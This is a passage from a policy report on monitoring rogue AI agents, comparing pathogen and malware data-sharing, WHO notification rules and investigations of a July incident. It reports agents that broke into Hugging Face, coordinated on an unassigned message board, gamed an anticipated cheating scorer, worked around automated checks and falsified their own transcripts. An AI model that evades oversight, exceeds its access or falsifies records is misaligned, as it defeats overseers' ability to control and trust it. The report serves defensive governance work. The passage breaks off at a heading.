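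The most damaging dispute began on October 1, 2025, when GISAID stopped updating the bulk file that Nextstrain, a public website that tracks how viruses evolve, used for its analyses. *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (Bedford and Neher, 2025) quotes GISAID's two reasons, which were that its resources were limited and that few people downloaded the regional data packages Nextstrain prepared. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself. Nextstrain declined because it changes the software continuously and wants to keep its own analyses separate from other people's.

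GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends the decision to end four such feeds and notes that all four users kept ordinary access. The case is strongest against a dashboard that GISAID says let anonymous visitors download details of over 17 million viruses, which would defeat the agreement's purpose. It is weakest against Nextstrain, which the statement does not accuse of breaching the terms. In February, Bedford and Neher said in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) that their GISAID-based analyses would stay on hold indefinitely. Nextstrain still updates a version of its analyses every week using open databases, but many countries contribute little data to them.

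GISAID writes the rules, investigates breaches and imposes the penalty, which is a concern even if every decision was correct. Its 2011 agreement lets it suspend access without notice and end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. When the operators of one dashboard appealed, an internal Compliance Board sided with GISAID. A user's next step under the agreement is arbitration in Germany, which few university laboratories could easily afford.

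### VirusTotal

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, which scans it with about 70 antivirus engines and shows which ones flag it as malicious. Antivirus companies whose engines missed the file receive a copy, so each upload can improve their products. Paying customers can search the whole collection and download files from it. The free automated service allows only 500 requests a day and bars commercial use.

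In 2016, some security companies were using other companies' verdicts without contributing an engine. VirusTotal then required companies to add their engines to its public scanner if they wanted to receive antivirus results through its automated service. It also required new engines to have passed independent testing. A center that monitors rogue agents could copy this rule by giving full access only to companies that also deposit material or report matches.

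VirusTotal's weakness is confidentiality. Many people upload a file to check whether it is safe, without realizing that strangers can download it. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned in 2022 that organizations were uploading confidential email attachments, sometimes automatically. In June 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of about 5,600 customers, including staff of US and German intelligence agencies. VirusTotal removed the list within an hour, but German-language newspapers had obtained it by July. Customers can now pay for private scans that VirusTotal does not share.

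| | GISAID | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Who deposits | Mostly public and university laboratories | Anyone |
| Who may see the material | Anyone who proves their identity and accepts the terms | Scan results are public; antivirus partners and paying customers can get the files |
| What users owe depositors | Credit and an attempt to collaborate | Nothing beyond the scan result |
| Who governs | The nonprofit and its own boards | Google |
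| How disputes end | Internal review, then arbitration | Each antivirus company rules on its own false alarms; Google decides on access and deletion |

A cloud company that had captured an agent would probably find both arrangements unacceptable. Sharing the agent through VirusTotal could expose data belonging to the company's customers, and GISAID's terms would leave the company little recourse if the collection's managers turned against it.

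### Depositors who want something in return

Many of the countries that supply virus samples want access to the resulting vaccines and drugs as well as credit. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is finished.

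In May 2026 WHO's member states gave themselves another year to negotiate the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the Pandemic Agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the models proposed by the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, existing sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on who holds the material and on when a user's duty to share benefits begins. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts, and that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September talks called for binding contracts with drug companies. The November round also ended without a final text, but according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement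 PABS Annex* (2026), the members still aim to finish by May 2027.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks countries should not bargain for benefits with access to samples, because a company can often get the same virus from another country and it is hard to prove which sequence went into a vaccine. He would have governments impose the duty to share benefits when they authorize or buy the product. His first reason is weaker for rogue agents, because a single company may hold the only full record of one, but his second is stronger, because nobody could easily prove which specimen had improved a monitoring system.

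A victim or cloud company that hands over a rogue agent's files is in a similar position to a country that shares samples from an outbreak. It could reasonably expect free use of any detection rules that others build from those files, and early warning if the agent turns up again. A collection should promise both in its standard terms, because the WHO talks show how long such bargaining can take once every party knows what it has to offer.

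### What a rogue-agent specimen would contain

A specimen would have several parts, usually in different hands.

| Part | Who could preserve it | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or the model's name and version | Developer, inference provider, owner of a captured machine | A working copy of a dangerous model; trade secrets |
| Harness and tools | Cloud company, victim | Reusable attack software |
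| Instructions and memory files | Cloud company, owner of a captured machine | Personal data; text that could influence an AI system reading it |
| Logs and written reasoning | Operator, inference provider, victim | Attack methods, stolen passwords, trade secrets |
| Payment records | Cloud company, cryptocurrency exchange | Financial details of innocent people |

Shutting an agent down can destroy much of this. For example, OpenAI's repair of its package store in July erased the message board. Before closing the account, a cloud company could reduce the loss by pausing the rented machine, copying its disk and working memory, and recording a fingerprint of the copy so that later readers can detect changes. If the agent were attacking someone, the company would have to cut its network connection first.

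Companies also need permission to keep the material, because privacy law and customer contracts often require deletion. In the US, the police can order a provider to preserve an account's existing records for 90 days and can renew the order once, but someone has to alert the police before the data is deleted.

### METR's access to OpenAI's records

The nearest precedent for outsiders examining such a specimen is Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the July attack for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI let three people work on its premises over three visits rather than releasing a collection. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to read the material.

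The terms gave OpenAI a lot of control:

- **Scope.** The parties agreed on seven questions covering June 26 to July 13. How the behavior arose in training, and the later break-in at OpenAI itself, were out of scope.
- **Material.** The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, plus a copy of the main message board. They could ask for more data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
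- **The model.** They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

The published report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't judge a redaction they can't see. But Wijk and colleagues also say that wanting to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions.

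The size of the sample mattered more than the redactions. The first two visits covered about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the board, and the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report written after the second visit would have missed this.

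Even in the fuller set, system resets had wiped parts of many transcripts, and at least 96 contained falsified entries. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had probably gained enough control to edit it. The investigators think significant tampering is unlikely. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the text. They saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule it out. Future investigators should have an unrelated model check a sample of the same transcripts.

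### Rebuilding an incident instead of sharing it

Another approach is to share a simulation. In November 2026 Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, described ROGUE-AI, a system from Texas A&M University that rebuilds reported incidents offline with invented data. It covers mistakes and hijackings by any AI agent, so many of its cases are not rogue agents. The method has four main steps:

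1. AI agents collect reports, check each one against the best available source and write down the cause it blames.
2. Other agents build a simulated version of the incident and a control that lacks only that cause.
3. Current models run the task several times in both versions.
4. Ordinary software inspects the final state and decides whether harm occurred.

A coding agent once deleted a company's live customer database. In a simulation of this incident, software tests wipe the live database, while in the control the same tests use a temporary one. Models destroyed the live records in about half of the simulation runs and none of the 15 control runs, which supports the reported cause.

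Wang and colleagues started with 253 reports. They corrected 76, found two that their sources contradicted, and built 108 replications of 96 incidents for an average of $3.28 each. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

The headline result, that 89% of the 108 replications reproduced the harm, is generous. In the main runs, current models reproduced it at least once in 57 replications, or 53%. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more succeeded only after the researchers adjusted the simulation. Only 32 replications met the study's statistical standard in the main runs.

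The project could rebuild only the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents start using a message board that nobody assigned to them. The break-out depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which an offline test cannot recreate. The project ran 70 agents on a small Anthropic model and gave 35 of them a task they could not finish. Of those, 11 posted requests for help. When a settings file listed a read-only site instead of the board, none of the 70 posted.

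Three of the 12 replications that never worked involved agents leaving a test environment, so the method is weakest for the incidents that matter most for monitoring rogue AI. A simulation also can't show which model an unknown agent runs on or whether two sightings involve the same agent. Investigators can still use one to test a suspected cause with few resources and without exposing real passwords or customers. Simulations would work better if incident reports included details that Wang and colleagues found are usually missing, such as the model's version, its instructions and what the agent read just before the harmful step.

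### Access according to hazard

A collection could match access to the harm each part might do.

| Tier | Contents | Who has access | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Case summaries, simulations with invented data | Anyone | Credit the depositor |
| Registered | Indicators, logs without names or secrets | Defenders who prove their identity | No onward sharing; report any matches |
| Supervised | Full logs, instructions, memory, harness | Vetted investigators on an isolated system | A reviewer checks whatever leaves |
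| Sealed | Unreleased weights, working attacks on unfixed flaws | The depositor or a designated laboratory | Outsiders submit tests and receive only the results |

Live passwords should not be stored in any of these tiers. Their owners should cancel them, and the collection should keep only coded fingerprints of them. Those fingerprints would still have let OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they held the same credentials. Material could move down a tier once a flaw is fixed. An outside panel should hear disputes, and managers should give written reasons before cutting off a user, except in an emergency.

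The July evidence fits this scheme fairly well. The transcripts would belong in the supervised tier and the research model in the sealed tier. The sealed tier's tests would have let the investigators check how the model behaved without possessing it, but OpenAI gave them no equivalent.

One risk is that attackers would use the collection to improve their own agents. Criminals test malware against antivirus engines, but VirusTotal is a poor place to do this because it shares uploads, which can alert defenders. Some therefore paid for Scan4You, a rival service that promised not to share files. US prosecutors said one customer tested malware there that later stole payment card numbers from a retailer. The upper tiers restrict access to full harnesses and working attacks because these would help such people. Case summaries would help them much less, and restricting unmodified open-weight models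 would protect nobody, since those models are already public.

Future models could also learn from the collection how investigators caught earlier agents. A related result from Wang and colleagues is slightly reassuring. Three models that were shown the opening of each simulation named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and those 12 reproduced the harm about as often as the rest. But the models in that study weren't trying to avoid detection. Developers could agree not to train on the collection, and its managers could add a distinctive marker to every file so that developers can filter out stray copies. Neither measure would stop an agent from reading a public page while it works, so the detection rules should stay out of the open tier.

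## Notification and verification between countries

A national law can make a company report to its own government, but a rogue agent may run in one country, attack a company in a second and pay its bills through an exchange in a third. Diseases also cross borders, and the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 197 states, require governments to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could spread abroad. The current version dates from 2005, two years after SARS, and also covers hazards such as contaminated food and chemical or radioactive leaks.

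### How the IHR work

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the text now in force for most countries. The procedure has five main steps:

1. **Assess.** National officials assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
2. **Decide.** They use a flowchart in Annex 2 to decide whether WHO needs to know.
3. **Notify.** If it does, the country's national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It then keeps sending details such as case counts and laboratory results.
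4. **Verify.** WHO may also use unofficial reports, but before acting on one it must ask the country concerned to verify it. The country has 24 hours to reply and to share what it knows.
5. **Declare.** WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern.

Under Annex 2, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human flu. For other events, officials answer four questions:

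- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A country that answers "yes" to two of the questions must notify WHO. For example, a cluster of pneumonia with an unknown cause is unusual, and cases among hospital staff suggest a serious impact, so the country must report the cluster even if it hasn't spread abroad. If officials know too little to answer the questions, they should still keep WHO informed.

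WHO generally does not share a country's notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local controls are likely to fail. If a country refuses WHO's help in assessing an event, WHO should share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough. WHO has no right to send in inspectors, and the IHR set no penalties for a country that does not report an event.

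An emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General hears from a committee of experts and then decides. Declaring an emergency allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as "non-binding advice".

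### The amendments of September 2025

The latest amendments to the IHR took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. They added a higher alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Each country must now name an authority to coordinate its work under the IHR. A new committee of member states will help countries carry out the rules but cannot punish them. Negotiators rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency, so WHO still has no formal lower alert.

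Eleven countries rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first, so their rejections may be temporary. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons. All eleven remain bound by the earlier rules.

*The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2025) argues that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. The text of the amendments does not support this, because WHO's recommendations remain advice and countries keep the right to make their own health laws. Still, the objection suggests that a treaty on rogue agents might meet similar resistance, since it would deal with companies and computer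 networks that governments guard at least as closely as health policy.

### Unofficial reports

Governments can be slow to report, so WHO also relies on event-based surveillance of news, rumors and informal reports. One source is ProMED, an email and web service founded in 1994. Its specialists review outbreak reports and publish them with comments.

WHO's main tool for this work is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). According to *Global public health intelligence*, the system collects material from news sites, social media, government pages and expert blogs, and uses language software to help staff find warning signs. EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 countries use it. WHO launched a new version with more AI tools in October 2025.

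Most of what such a system collects is irrelevant. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease agency used EIOS from June to October 2023. Its staff found 425 events in 99,945 articles, about one per 235 articles. They detected eight of the events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. This comparison somewhat overstates the agency's lead, because WHO may have known about an event for days while waiting for a government to verify it.

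WHO learned of the COVID-19 outbreak from public sources, but it still depended on China for the details. On December 31, 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and EIOS picked up a report of the same cluster on ProMED. WHO asked China for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, later than the IHR's 24-hour limit.

The volunteers who searched websites for traces of AI agents in 2026 were also doing event-based surveillance, but they could not report their findings to anyone with the power to formally ask a government to verify them.

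### How GOARN sends a team

A country that cannot handle an outbreak alone can ask for help from the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO and its partners set up in 2000. Its members include public health institutes, laboratories, universities and aid groups. A deployment usually works like this:

1. The country asks WHO for help or accepts an offer of it.
2. WHO staff send the network a list of the skills needed, such as laboratory work or contact tracing.
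3. Member institutions put forward experts, and WHO selects a team with the country's agreement.
4. The team works alongside the national health ministry. The experts' employers usually keep paying their salaries, and WHO covers their travel.

The network lets WHO send specialists without employing them all year. A similar list of investigators from AI institutes, security companies and universities would help countries that have large data centers but few AI specialists. The three outsiders who examined the July attack at OpenAI were a small, improvised version of such a team. Like a GOARN team, they needed an invitation.

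### How well notification works

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested Annex 2 on 175 past events. An investigator answered its four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern.

| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
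|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 requires a report | 44 | 80 |
| Annex 2 requires no report | 2 | 49 |
| Total | 46 | 129 |

The questions flagged 96% of the important events but ruled out only 38% of the others, so about two-thirds of the reports would have been false alarms. Edelstein and colleagues consider this acceptable as long as countries send few reports. Countries did send few in the early years. By December 2011, more than four years after the rules took effect, WHO's secure website listed 24 events reported by the US, half of them linked to flu, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

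The investigator's answers matched the experts' later view in only 50% of cases on seriousness and 58% on unusualness, but in 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. Anyone adapting the questions should therefore define "serious" and "unusual" more tightly.

Because one investigator made every decision, the study cannot show whether officials in different countries would agree. Edelstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of national focal points that found high agreement. That earlier study was too small to measure accuracy well, since it estimated sensitivity (80%) from five events and specificity (50%) from four.

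Focal points also report more slowly than the rules require. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) drew responses from 121 of the 196 focal points in late 2019. 69% of respondents said they usually notified WHO 24 to 48 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. These are their own estimates, so the true delays may well be longer.

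More than 35% of those surveyed needed officials in other ministries or agencies to approve a notification first. Approval does not have to be slow. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point gets sign-off from the health department and still has to notify WHO within 24 hours of confirming a listed disease. But 41% said their lack of authority affected how promptly they reported. An AI focal point would have the same trouble if it had to ask a trade ministry or an intelligence agency for permission.

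WHO can also be slow. It learned of Guinea's Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August 8, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

### The cost of reporting first

On November 24, 2021, South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Within two days, the UK, the US and many European governments announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Dutch laboratories then found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa's announcement.

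Countries that reported outbreaks in the past lost a great deal of money. Cash and Narasimhan (2000), in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, estimate that Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic cost about $770 million and India's 1994 plague outbreak about $1.7 billion. The diseases themselves caused some of these losses, but trade and travel restrictions stricter than the risk justified added to them.

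The IHR are meant to prevent such overreaction, but they let countries go further than WHO recommends. The 2025 amendments did little to change this. They allow the Director-General to help the countries concerned reach an understanding, but not to overrule either side.

Fear of penalties affects reporting. In Packer and colleagues' survey, 40% of focal points said concern about their country's image affected how promptly they notified WHO, and 33% mentioned trade or tourism. Only 5% admitted they had ever decided not to report a possible emergency, but this is hard to admit in a survey run with WHO.

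A government that reported a rogue agent might similarly see other countries ban its companies' models or block traffic from its cloud services. Governments could agree to block only the addresses and accounts named in a report, and only briefly, but South Africa's experience suggests some would break that agreement under pressure. Keeping early reports confidential, as WHO does, would probably protect the reporting country better.

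### The four questions for a rogue agent

The following version of the questions is an illustration, and no government uses it. As in Annex 2, two "yes" answers would require a notification.

| Annex 2 asks about | Version for a rogue agent | Example of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | Has the agent caused serious harm, gained the access to do so, or escaped its operator's ability to stop it? | It controls a hospital's servers |
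| Unusual event | Does it do something that no confirmed case has done before, or is its operator unknown? | It pays for its own computing |
| International spread | Has it reached systems in another country, or could it easily do so? | A second copy appears on a foreign server |
| Travel or trade restrictions | Are other countries likely to block a model, a company or a cloud service because of it? | A foreign regulator asks whether the model is safe |

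Countries should report some cases without going through the questions first, as they do with smallpox. A confirmed self-sustaining agent would be an obvious candidate, because it could move abroad at any time and nobody would be responsible for it.

The answers for the July attack on Hugging Face change as the evidence comes in.

| | June 27: OpenAI finds agents coordinating | July 16: Hugging Face announces the break-in | July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
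|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | No known harm outside OpenAI | Yes, agents had gained administrator-level access | Yes |
| Unusual event | Yes | Yes, the operator was unknown | Yes, no similar case was known |
| International spread | Unclear | Yes, the agents could have been running anywhere | Less likely, since OpenAI had begun stopping them |
| Restrictions | No | Unlikely | Possible |
| Result | Keep the international body informed | Notify | Notify |

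If US officials had learned of the attack on July 16, the IHR's limits of 48 and 24 hours would have given them until July 19 to notify, one day before OpenAI made the link. The notice might have prompted companies abroad to search their records, but it probably would not have solved the case sooner, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both US companies and a single domestic office could have compared their evidence.

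An international notice would matter more if the operator and the victim were in different countries. Suppose the host name in Hugging Face's records had belonged to a company in Shenzhen. US officials would have needed someone in China to ask whether the company was running a test, and a reply within a day could have stopped them from treating an accident as an attack by the Chinese state.

The rewritten questions would also produce many false alarms. Agents are so new that almost any incident would count as unusual, so in practice one more "yes" would be enough to require notification. Officials could reduce false alarms by keeping a public list of confirmed behavior and counting an event as unusual only if it goes beyond the list.

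### What is missing

No organization has the standing to ask a government whether a rogue agent is running on its territory. WHO can ask about a disease because states have agreed in advance to answer. A security company or a research group that found signs of an agent abroad could email the government there, but the government would have no obligation to reply.

Most countries also have no office clearly responsible for receiving such a question. Many do have a national cyber response team, and the United Nations launched a directory of national contacts for serious computer incidents in May 2024. These offices could serve as focal points if governments gave them the authority to question AI developers and cloud companies. Without that authority, they could only forward messages, which would be of little use when an agent could move to another server within minutes.

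Verification without a government's consent is the hardest thing to obtain, and WHO does not have it either. The team it sent to study the origins of COVID-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021 and had trouble obtaining raw data on early patients. Stronger legal rights do not fully solve the problem. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have treaty rights of access to nuclear sites, but North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

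People in other countries could verify some things about a rogue agent. A payment company might see its wallet, a foreign cloud company might host one of its copies, and a honeypot might record its behavior. Similarly, the IHR already ask countries to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about health risks they identify outside their borders through imported or exported cases. But if an agent ran in one data center and contacted nobody abroad who was watching for it, other countries would depend on the host government's word. That government might refuse to answer even if it had nothing to do with the agent, because an honest search could expose its own hacking operations.

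### What exists now

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel is the closest thing to an IHR notification line between the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. Its value depends on whether they agree what counts as an incident, who must answer and how quickly. A line alone is not enough, because the other side may not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

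Rehearsals would help. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, credit regular exercises with strengthening contact between WHO and governments in the Western Pacific. They worked for the WHO office that runs the system, so their view is not independent, but drills require few resources. The US and China could test their channel a few times a year with an invented incident and measure how long each side takes to reply.

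Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, founded an international network of government AI institutes in November 2024. The members mainly work on methods for testing models and have run joint tests, so they have the technical skill to assess a report about a rogue agent. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the first institutes cannot make a company pause a release and rely on developers' goodwill for access to models. The network has no duty to warn its members about incidents, although they could agree on one without a treaty.

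In their Arcadia paper, Bollinger and colleagues propose a third arrangement, an international monitoring body independent of AI companies and of any single government. Governments, AI institutes, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts would all contribute observations, mostly from public sources. The body would look for early signs of loss of control and share them, but leave regulation and emergency response to others. The paper compares this body with disease networks that combine reports from many places, and with the IAEA's use of open sources alongside inspections.

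The proposed budget is about $50 million over the first two to three years. That is at most $25 million a year, less than a third of what BioWatch, the US air-testing program, cost in 2015. Most of the money would come from charitable foundations, with a limit on the share from any one donor or region. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in this plan. Foundations can lose interest, they are not accountable to voters, and those that fund AI safety are concentrated in the US and Britain. The body would also attract spies, and it could not force cloud companies to hand over their private records, which would contain much of the best evidence.

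### A treaty, a network or a monitor

| | Treaty duty | Voluntary network | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Governments must answer questions | Can start with offices that already exist | Can publish findings that governments would rather hide |
| Main weakness | Slow to negotiate, and countries can refuse to join | Members can stay silent when it matters most | Sees mostly public evidence |
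| Closest health example | The IHR | GOARN | ProMED |

Only a treaty could oblige a government to answer, and that obligation matters most when the answer would embarrass it. However, the US proposed the first of the recent IHR amendments in January 2022, and the main package took effect more than three and a half years later. Eleven countries rejected it, even though nearly every country had already accepted the rules it revised. A new treaty on rogue agents would probably take longer, and AI could change a great deal in the meantime.

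A voluntary network could begin within months. Relatively few countries host the leading AI developers and the largest cloud companies, so even a small group of them could cover much of the relevant computing. The network would be much weaker without China, whose companies produce the strongest open-weight models. The US-China channel could partly make up for China's absence if American officials were free to pass on warnings from the network's other members.

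The independent monitor would be the best protection against governments that keep quiet together, for instance to shield a company they all depend on. On its own, though, it could not make anyone reply to the warnings it published, just as ProMED could not without WHO.

The most practical course is to start the network and the monitor together, and have the network's focal points agree to answer the monitor's questions within a day. Public health developed in a similar order. ProMED began in 1994 and GOARN in 2000, and the 2005 revision of the IHR then gave WHO a firm legal basis for using unofficial reports. Governments could later write a narrow treaty around whatever worked. It might require each country to name a focal point, reply to a verification request within 24 hours and report any confirmed self-sustaining agent. Such a treaty would not open data centers to foreign inspectors,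 so governments would find it easier to accept but could still lie.

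## Where the comparison with disease and cyber threats fails

The methods in the preceding sections come from work on germs and human attackers, and rogue agents differ from both. Some differences only require a change of design, but others make part of a template unusable.

### Agents can read the detection rules

Pathogens evade tests through selection. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA targeted by two widely used tests. Infected patients tested negative and went untreated, so the strain became much more common in counties that used those tests. Malware changes because its developers rewrite it, but an AI agent could read a published detection rule and change its own behavior the same day.

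The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face did something close to this. They inferred from the published paper on their test that an automated scorer would search the records of their work for cheating. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed showed clear interest in tampering with those records. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents' belief in it gave them a reason to study the scorer and did not deter them from cheating. Information can also help agents avoid traps. In the earlier honeypot experiment, an agent that knew the telltale signs spotted nearly every decoy.

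Knowing a rule is not always enough to evade it, though. An agent that needs computing power has to get it from somewhere, and Bollinger and colleagues think it cannot fully hide the traces this leaves. The July agents were also short-sighted about evasion, mostly working around whichever automated check blocked their next step, but a more capable agent might plan further ahead.

Test makers solved the Swedish problem by adding a second stretch of DNA to the test. A monitor for agents should also combine several signals, at least one of which is expensive to fake, such as who has paid for months of computing. Health agencies can publish their methods in full because bacteria can't use that information to evade detection. Monitors of AI agents should publish the case definition, which many organizations need to apply, but keep the exact triggers private and change them regularly. Secrecy makes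 faulty triggers harder to notice, so an outside auditor should test them and publish their error rates.

### Agents can act before people verify

At about 04:40 UTC on July 11, an agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the message board who were working on Hugging Face rose from about 20% at that time to more than 90% by that afternoon. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's timeline, reports that it took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from the first foothold to full control of some machines. By contrast, the International Health Regulations allow officials three days to assess and report an event.

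Marcus Hutchins, who halted the WannaCry worm, is unimpressed by such figures. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he argues that attacks have been automated since a Cornell student released a worm in 1988, and that familiar preventive measures stop even the fastest attacks without any AI. The Slammer worm of 2003 is evidence for his point about speed, since it infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. The laboratory AI worm took a week to break into nearly three-quarters of its small test network, as Fortune (2026) reported.

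AI agents attack in more varied ways than earlier worms, but not faster. WannaCry relied on a predetermined flaw, so one patch protected a machine from it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out a separate strategy for each target. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* estimates that an agent can try five hundred approaches where a human hacker might test five. Hutchins's preventive measures would still leave an agent fewer openings, but defenders could no longer rely on a single patch.

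People also caused much of the delay in July. OpenAI's responders had good evidence on June 27 but let the run continue, so a faster sensor would not have helped. The better remedy is to decide in advance who may order a short, reversible pause before anyone has verified the alarm. A person should still approve anything that is hard to undo, such as deleting an account. Attackers might trigger pauses to disrupt an innocent customer, so companies would need to limit how long an automatic pause lasts.

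### The subject can falsify the evidence

Unlike a virus, a rogue agent produces much of the evidence about itself and can alter it. About 7% of the July transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained clear falsifications, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears in the record with the output "SPOOFTEST". The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. They also could not rule out subtler falsification.

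The investigators' AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack, and it made some serious mistakes:

- One Sol agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A third described a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that it was deceptive. A further Sol agent, asked to review the case, found it less worrying because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

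Without AI, however, three people could not have covered the material in six days.

Falsified evidence is not new to cyber defense. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators. The July falsifications were also far from complete. The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, and their preparations for falsifying a record remained visible in the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

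Investigators should routinely make such comparisons, preferably between records held by different organizations. In this case, OpenAI supplied both sets. Companies should also store logs where the agent cannot reach them.

Investigators could estimate how many falsifications an AI reader misses by planting some themselves. Suppose they add 50 false entries to a set of transcripts and the reader finds 40 of them, or 80%. If it also finds 96 real falsifications, the transcripts probably contain about 96 ÷ 0.8 = 120 real ones. This estimate would be too low if the real falsifications were subtler than the planted ones.

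Some false evidence will come from error rather than deceit. SANS, a security training institute, advises defenders to prepare for large numbers of hallucinated artifacts, meaning things a model has made up.

### The reporter may have built the agent

Unlike a doctor who reports measles, the company that knows most about a rogue agent may have created the threat by training the agent, and reporting it can lead to lawsuits. *AI Agents Hijacked a German Programming Wiki for Two Months* (Security Arsenal, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed publicly disclosing its agents' use of the German wiki. Later in September, researchers linked further attacks to OpenAI's agents (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*).

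Public health has faced this conflict too. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992. Outside scientists then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. The map was persuasive because the scientists who made it were independent of the laboratory.

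Developers should stay involved and keep their duty to report, because they often hold the only evidence that can confirm a case. But victims, cloud companies and independent researchers need a way to report that does not go through the developer. When a developer invites investigators in, a public body should choose the questions and dates. OpenAI set the dates for the July investigation, and its own investigation process was out of scope.

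A public body can have the same conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute published a review of its own tests, in which models carried out 19 malicious actions. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos and two to OpenAI's Sol. The institute deserves credit for publishing the review, but an organization that runs such tests should not be the only judge of its own incidents.

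### Copies of one model share weaknesses

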